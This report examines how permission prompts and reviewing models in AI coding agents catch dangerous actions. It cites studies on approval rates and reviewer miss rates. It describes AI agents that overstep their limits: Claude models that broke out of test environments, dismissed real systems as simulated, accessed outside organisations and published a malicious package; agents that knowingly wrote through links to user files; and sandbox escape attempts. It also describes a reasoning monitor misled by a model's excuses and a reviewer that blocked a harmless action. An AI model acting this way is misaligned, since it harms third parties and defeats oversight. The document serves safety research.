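Anthropic says its link warning dates from 5 February 2026, before Wiz's report, and came from an internal security review. Wiz had noticed the warning only in much later versions, from 2.1.173 onwards. At first Wiz wrote that Anthropic had declined to comment on whether the report prompted the change, but Anthropic later said that the refusal was an automatic reply.

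Wiz tested the tools but not their users, so its results don't show how many people would have refused if the prompt had named the real file.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported when it introduced auto mode. This rate doesn't measure how often people approve something they should have refused.

A study that Anthropic commissioned directly measures whether reviewers notice a dangerous command. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew the company was evaluating them, but not what it was looking for. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

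Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only the testers, by only the classifier, and by neither.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
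| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a person after the classifier would have helped very little. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers refused 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Six refusals are too few to measure this difference well, but it suggests that people and classifiers may overlook some of the same dangers.

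Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This gives some support for asking fewer questions, but even early in a session, testers failed to refuse about five in six dangerous commands.

The dangerous command was in plain view, so the testers either didn't read it or didn't understand it. Their problem differed from the one Wiz found, which was missing information. A prompt that names `/home/ana/diary.txt` gives Ana the information she needs to refuse, but she still has to read it.

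Ana might do better than the testers, because they had none of their own files at stake and she would recognise her diary more easily than an unfamiliar command. Anthropic did not report separate results for prompts about outside paths. It also published the study to support making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own modes and may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

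### Models that identified the target and went on

The acting model sometimes has the information that the prompt leaves out. In Wiz's tests, Amazon Q's agent identified the link in its reasoning and wrote through it anyway. Claude Code's agent also identified the link's real target. Augment's agent told the user in the chat that the supposed settings file was really a shell configuration file, and then changed it.

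In other cases, models had evidence that they had left a test environment and explained it away. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to act on.

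Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents in July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. At the time, Anthropic thought the Claude models had acted on real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief.

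In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When researchers later showed the same model each tool result separately, it judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, it clearly said the system was real following only about 1% of its actions.

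The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When the model saw stronger signs of a real system just before committing to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

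Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, because the company's site was reachable and its name nearly matched that of the fictional target. In the unaltered replays, it acted on the site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a long-established business hardly changed this (67%). A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all of that activity was reading. A firm message from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

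Opus 4.7 had already identified the target as real, so the useful fact for it was whether it had permission. A coding harness could tell the agent both where a link leads and whether the user has allowed access to that place. A message such as "This link leads to `/home/ana/diary.txt`" leaves permission unclear, and in these incidents the models went ahead with the task when permission was unclear.

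The researchers reminded Mythos 5 to act only on the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A rule stated at the start of a long session may therefore have little effect by the time the agent reaches the boundary, which is a reason for the harness to repeat the rule there.

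Models also need a way to give up. An internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down, and went looking for it on other organisations' systems. It eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When the researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work.

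In these cases, the models were running without their normal safeguards and had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But it found a milder form in simulated coding tasks that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Newer models therefore seem much better at respecting a boundary, though Anthropic is cautious about applying simulation results to real systems.

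A model can fail this way without mistakenly believing it is offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### Published error rates for reviewing models

A reviewing model can fail by giving no usable answer, blocking harmless work, or approving something harmful. Li and colleagues tested for the first two.

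Researchers tested Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's reviewer by replacing the reviewer's reply with five kinds of failure: a malformed answer, an empty answer, a server error, a dropped connection and a long wait with no reply. In all ten cases, the harness blocked the action after one to three minutes of retries. An attacker who disables the reviewer can therefore delay the agent but can't get an action approved that way.

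With GPT-6.1 Sol as the reviewer, Codex approved 30 of 30 harmless actions and Claude Code approved 14 of the 15 that reached its reviewer. The reviewer refused the other action, which involved a harmless test file, as irreversible destruction. The refusal message gave the agent the option of trying another tool, which is poor advice if the refusal is correct. Li and colleagues also found that Codex stores the reviewer's verdict in a file the agent can write to.

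The researchers chose not to look for harmful actions that the reviewers would approve, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored perfectly on the harmless actions. Other tests do look for such actions, and their results vary widely.

Anthropic tested the first version of auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic later had the safety company Apollo Research insert attacks into recorded coding sessions. Trębacz and colleagues tested Codex's reviewer on artificial cases of overreach and prompt injection.

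Two independent groups used vaguer requests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks for *Measuring the Permission Gate* about running software systems, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The requests made the user's goal clear but didn't specify which jobs or files the agent could touch. For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran the same tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba.

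| Test | Reviewer | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreach, 52 actions | Claude Code auto mode | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks, 1,000 attempts | Claude Code auto mode | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | Claude Code auto mode | 7% |
| Artificial overreach | Codex Auto-review | 9.7% |
| Artificial prompt injections | Codex Auto-review | 0.7% |
| Vague requests, April 2026 | Claude Code auto mode | 70% |
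| Vague requests, November 2026 | Claude Code | 54% |
| Vague requests, November 2026 | Codex | 93% |
| Vague requests, November 2026 | Qwen Code | 80% |

The companies mostly tested actions that are wrong on almost any reading of the request, while the independent groups tested actions that are wrong only if the user meant something narrower than what they wrote. These tests don't measure how often a reviewer fails in daily use, because nobody knows how often each kind of action comes up there.

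The figure for real overreach is the most relevant to ordinary users, but it comes from a small sample, with about nine misses in 52 and a Wilson interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic chose to accept some of those misses in order to block fewer ordinary actions. Auto mode's quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but let more of the overreaching actions through.

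Ji and colleagues found that auto mode does not review edits to files inside the project, so no improvement to the classifier would catch them. These edits made up 37% of the actions that changed something. When the usual command for a job was missing, agents often got the same result by editing a project file. Counting project-file edits, auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far.

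The results for prompt injection are much better, but much of this is due to the acting model rather than the reviewer. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate was only 0.09% even without a reviewer. The reviewer made a bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where Auto-review cut the attack success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

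### When the reviewer doesn't know the rule

In most of the cases Anthropic examined where auto mode missed real overreach, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a clearer request would help. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. According to the benchmark's answer, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved.

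Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. With these requests, the reviewers could barely tell good actions from bad. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the actions that went too far and 10% of the permitted ones.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating whose files, which part of the system and which component the agent could change. They asked the products' reviewers to judge the same actions again.

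| Product | Bad actions approved, before | After | Permitted actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because the reviewers judged the original requests again. The added sentences came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were as helpful as such sentences can be, whereas a user writing from memory would probably leave something out.

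When the three agents repeated the tasks with these sentences in the request, none proposed an action that went too far in 384 runs. A sentence that helps the reviewer can therefore also keep the acting model from making the mistake.

A stronger reviewer did little to make up for the lack of a clear rule. Replacing Codex's usual reviewer with a larger OpenAI model raised misses from 77 to 82 out of 84. By contrast, Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models were better at judging both risk and the user's intentions. The results may differ because OpenAI's tests contained fewer cases with a missing rule. A larger model in Claude Code cut misses from ten to one out of 24, but only because it refused to answer and the harness treated each refusal as a block. In another test, it blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

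Facts about the target helped only once the reviewer knew the rule. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same checking procedure. With the original requests, the models missed 58% of the bad actions, and 59% when they also received tool results and details such as each file's owner. When told the rule, they missed 9%, and the same extra information cut this to 1%.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to delete her old photos, and a link in the workspace leads to `/home/ana/media/photos`. The reviewer can see from the resolved path where the files are, but not whether she meant to include them. If she adds "only in this project", the path is enough to decide, but then the harness could apply her rule with an ordinary path check instead of a reviewing model. The model is most useful, but also least reliable, when a request is hard to express as a rule about paths.

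### Failures that more information would not cure

Seeing the agent's reasoning can even make a reviewer less likely to notice danger. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the recorded incidents. One monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. It flagged about half when the researchers removed the reasoning. This supports the design of auto mode, whose classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations. Anthropic estimates that auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's.

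But it would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, possibly because they looked like a normal security exercise, which auto mode is supposed to allow. The monitor that reads reasoning did better here, catching the incident because the model eventually recognised the harm and wrote about it. Hiding the agent's reasoning keeps a reviewer from being swayed by bad excuses, but it also hides the harm the agent occasionally admits to.

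Approval can also fail when the prompt is accurate and the reviewer answers carefully. In the working draft *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested whether Claude Code's actions stayed within what a user had approved. In one test, the approved action was an exact Git command for saving work. The project had a hook that added every changed file before each save, and in nine of 20 runs the command also saved changes to a scratch file that the user had meant to leave out. Nobody had altered the command, and no attacker was involved. Wang set up the hook for the test, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in real projects.

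Wang also built a prototype that ties each approval to one person, agent, session and command. In tests, it stopped one agent from using another's approval and a new session from using an old approval. It made almost no difference in the Git case, because the agent ran exactly the command the user had approved.

Review also didn't help when a user had approved a project's test command and a script run by that command read a file that wasn't mentioned in the approval. A reviewer who sees only the test command has no reason to object. If the file were Ana's diary, a sandbox around the process could block the read, or YoloFS could prompt her about it.
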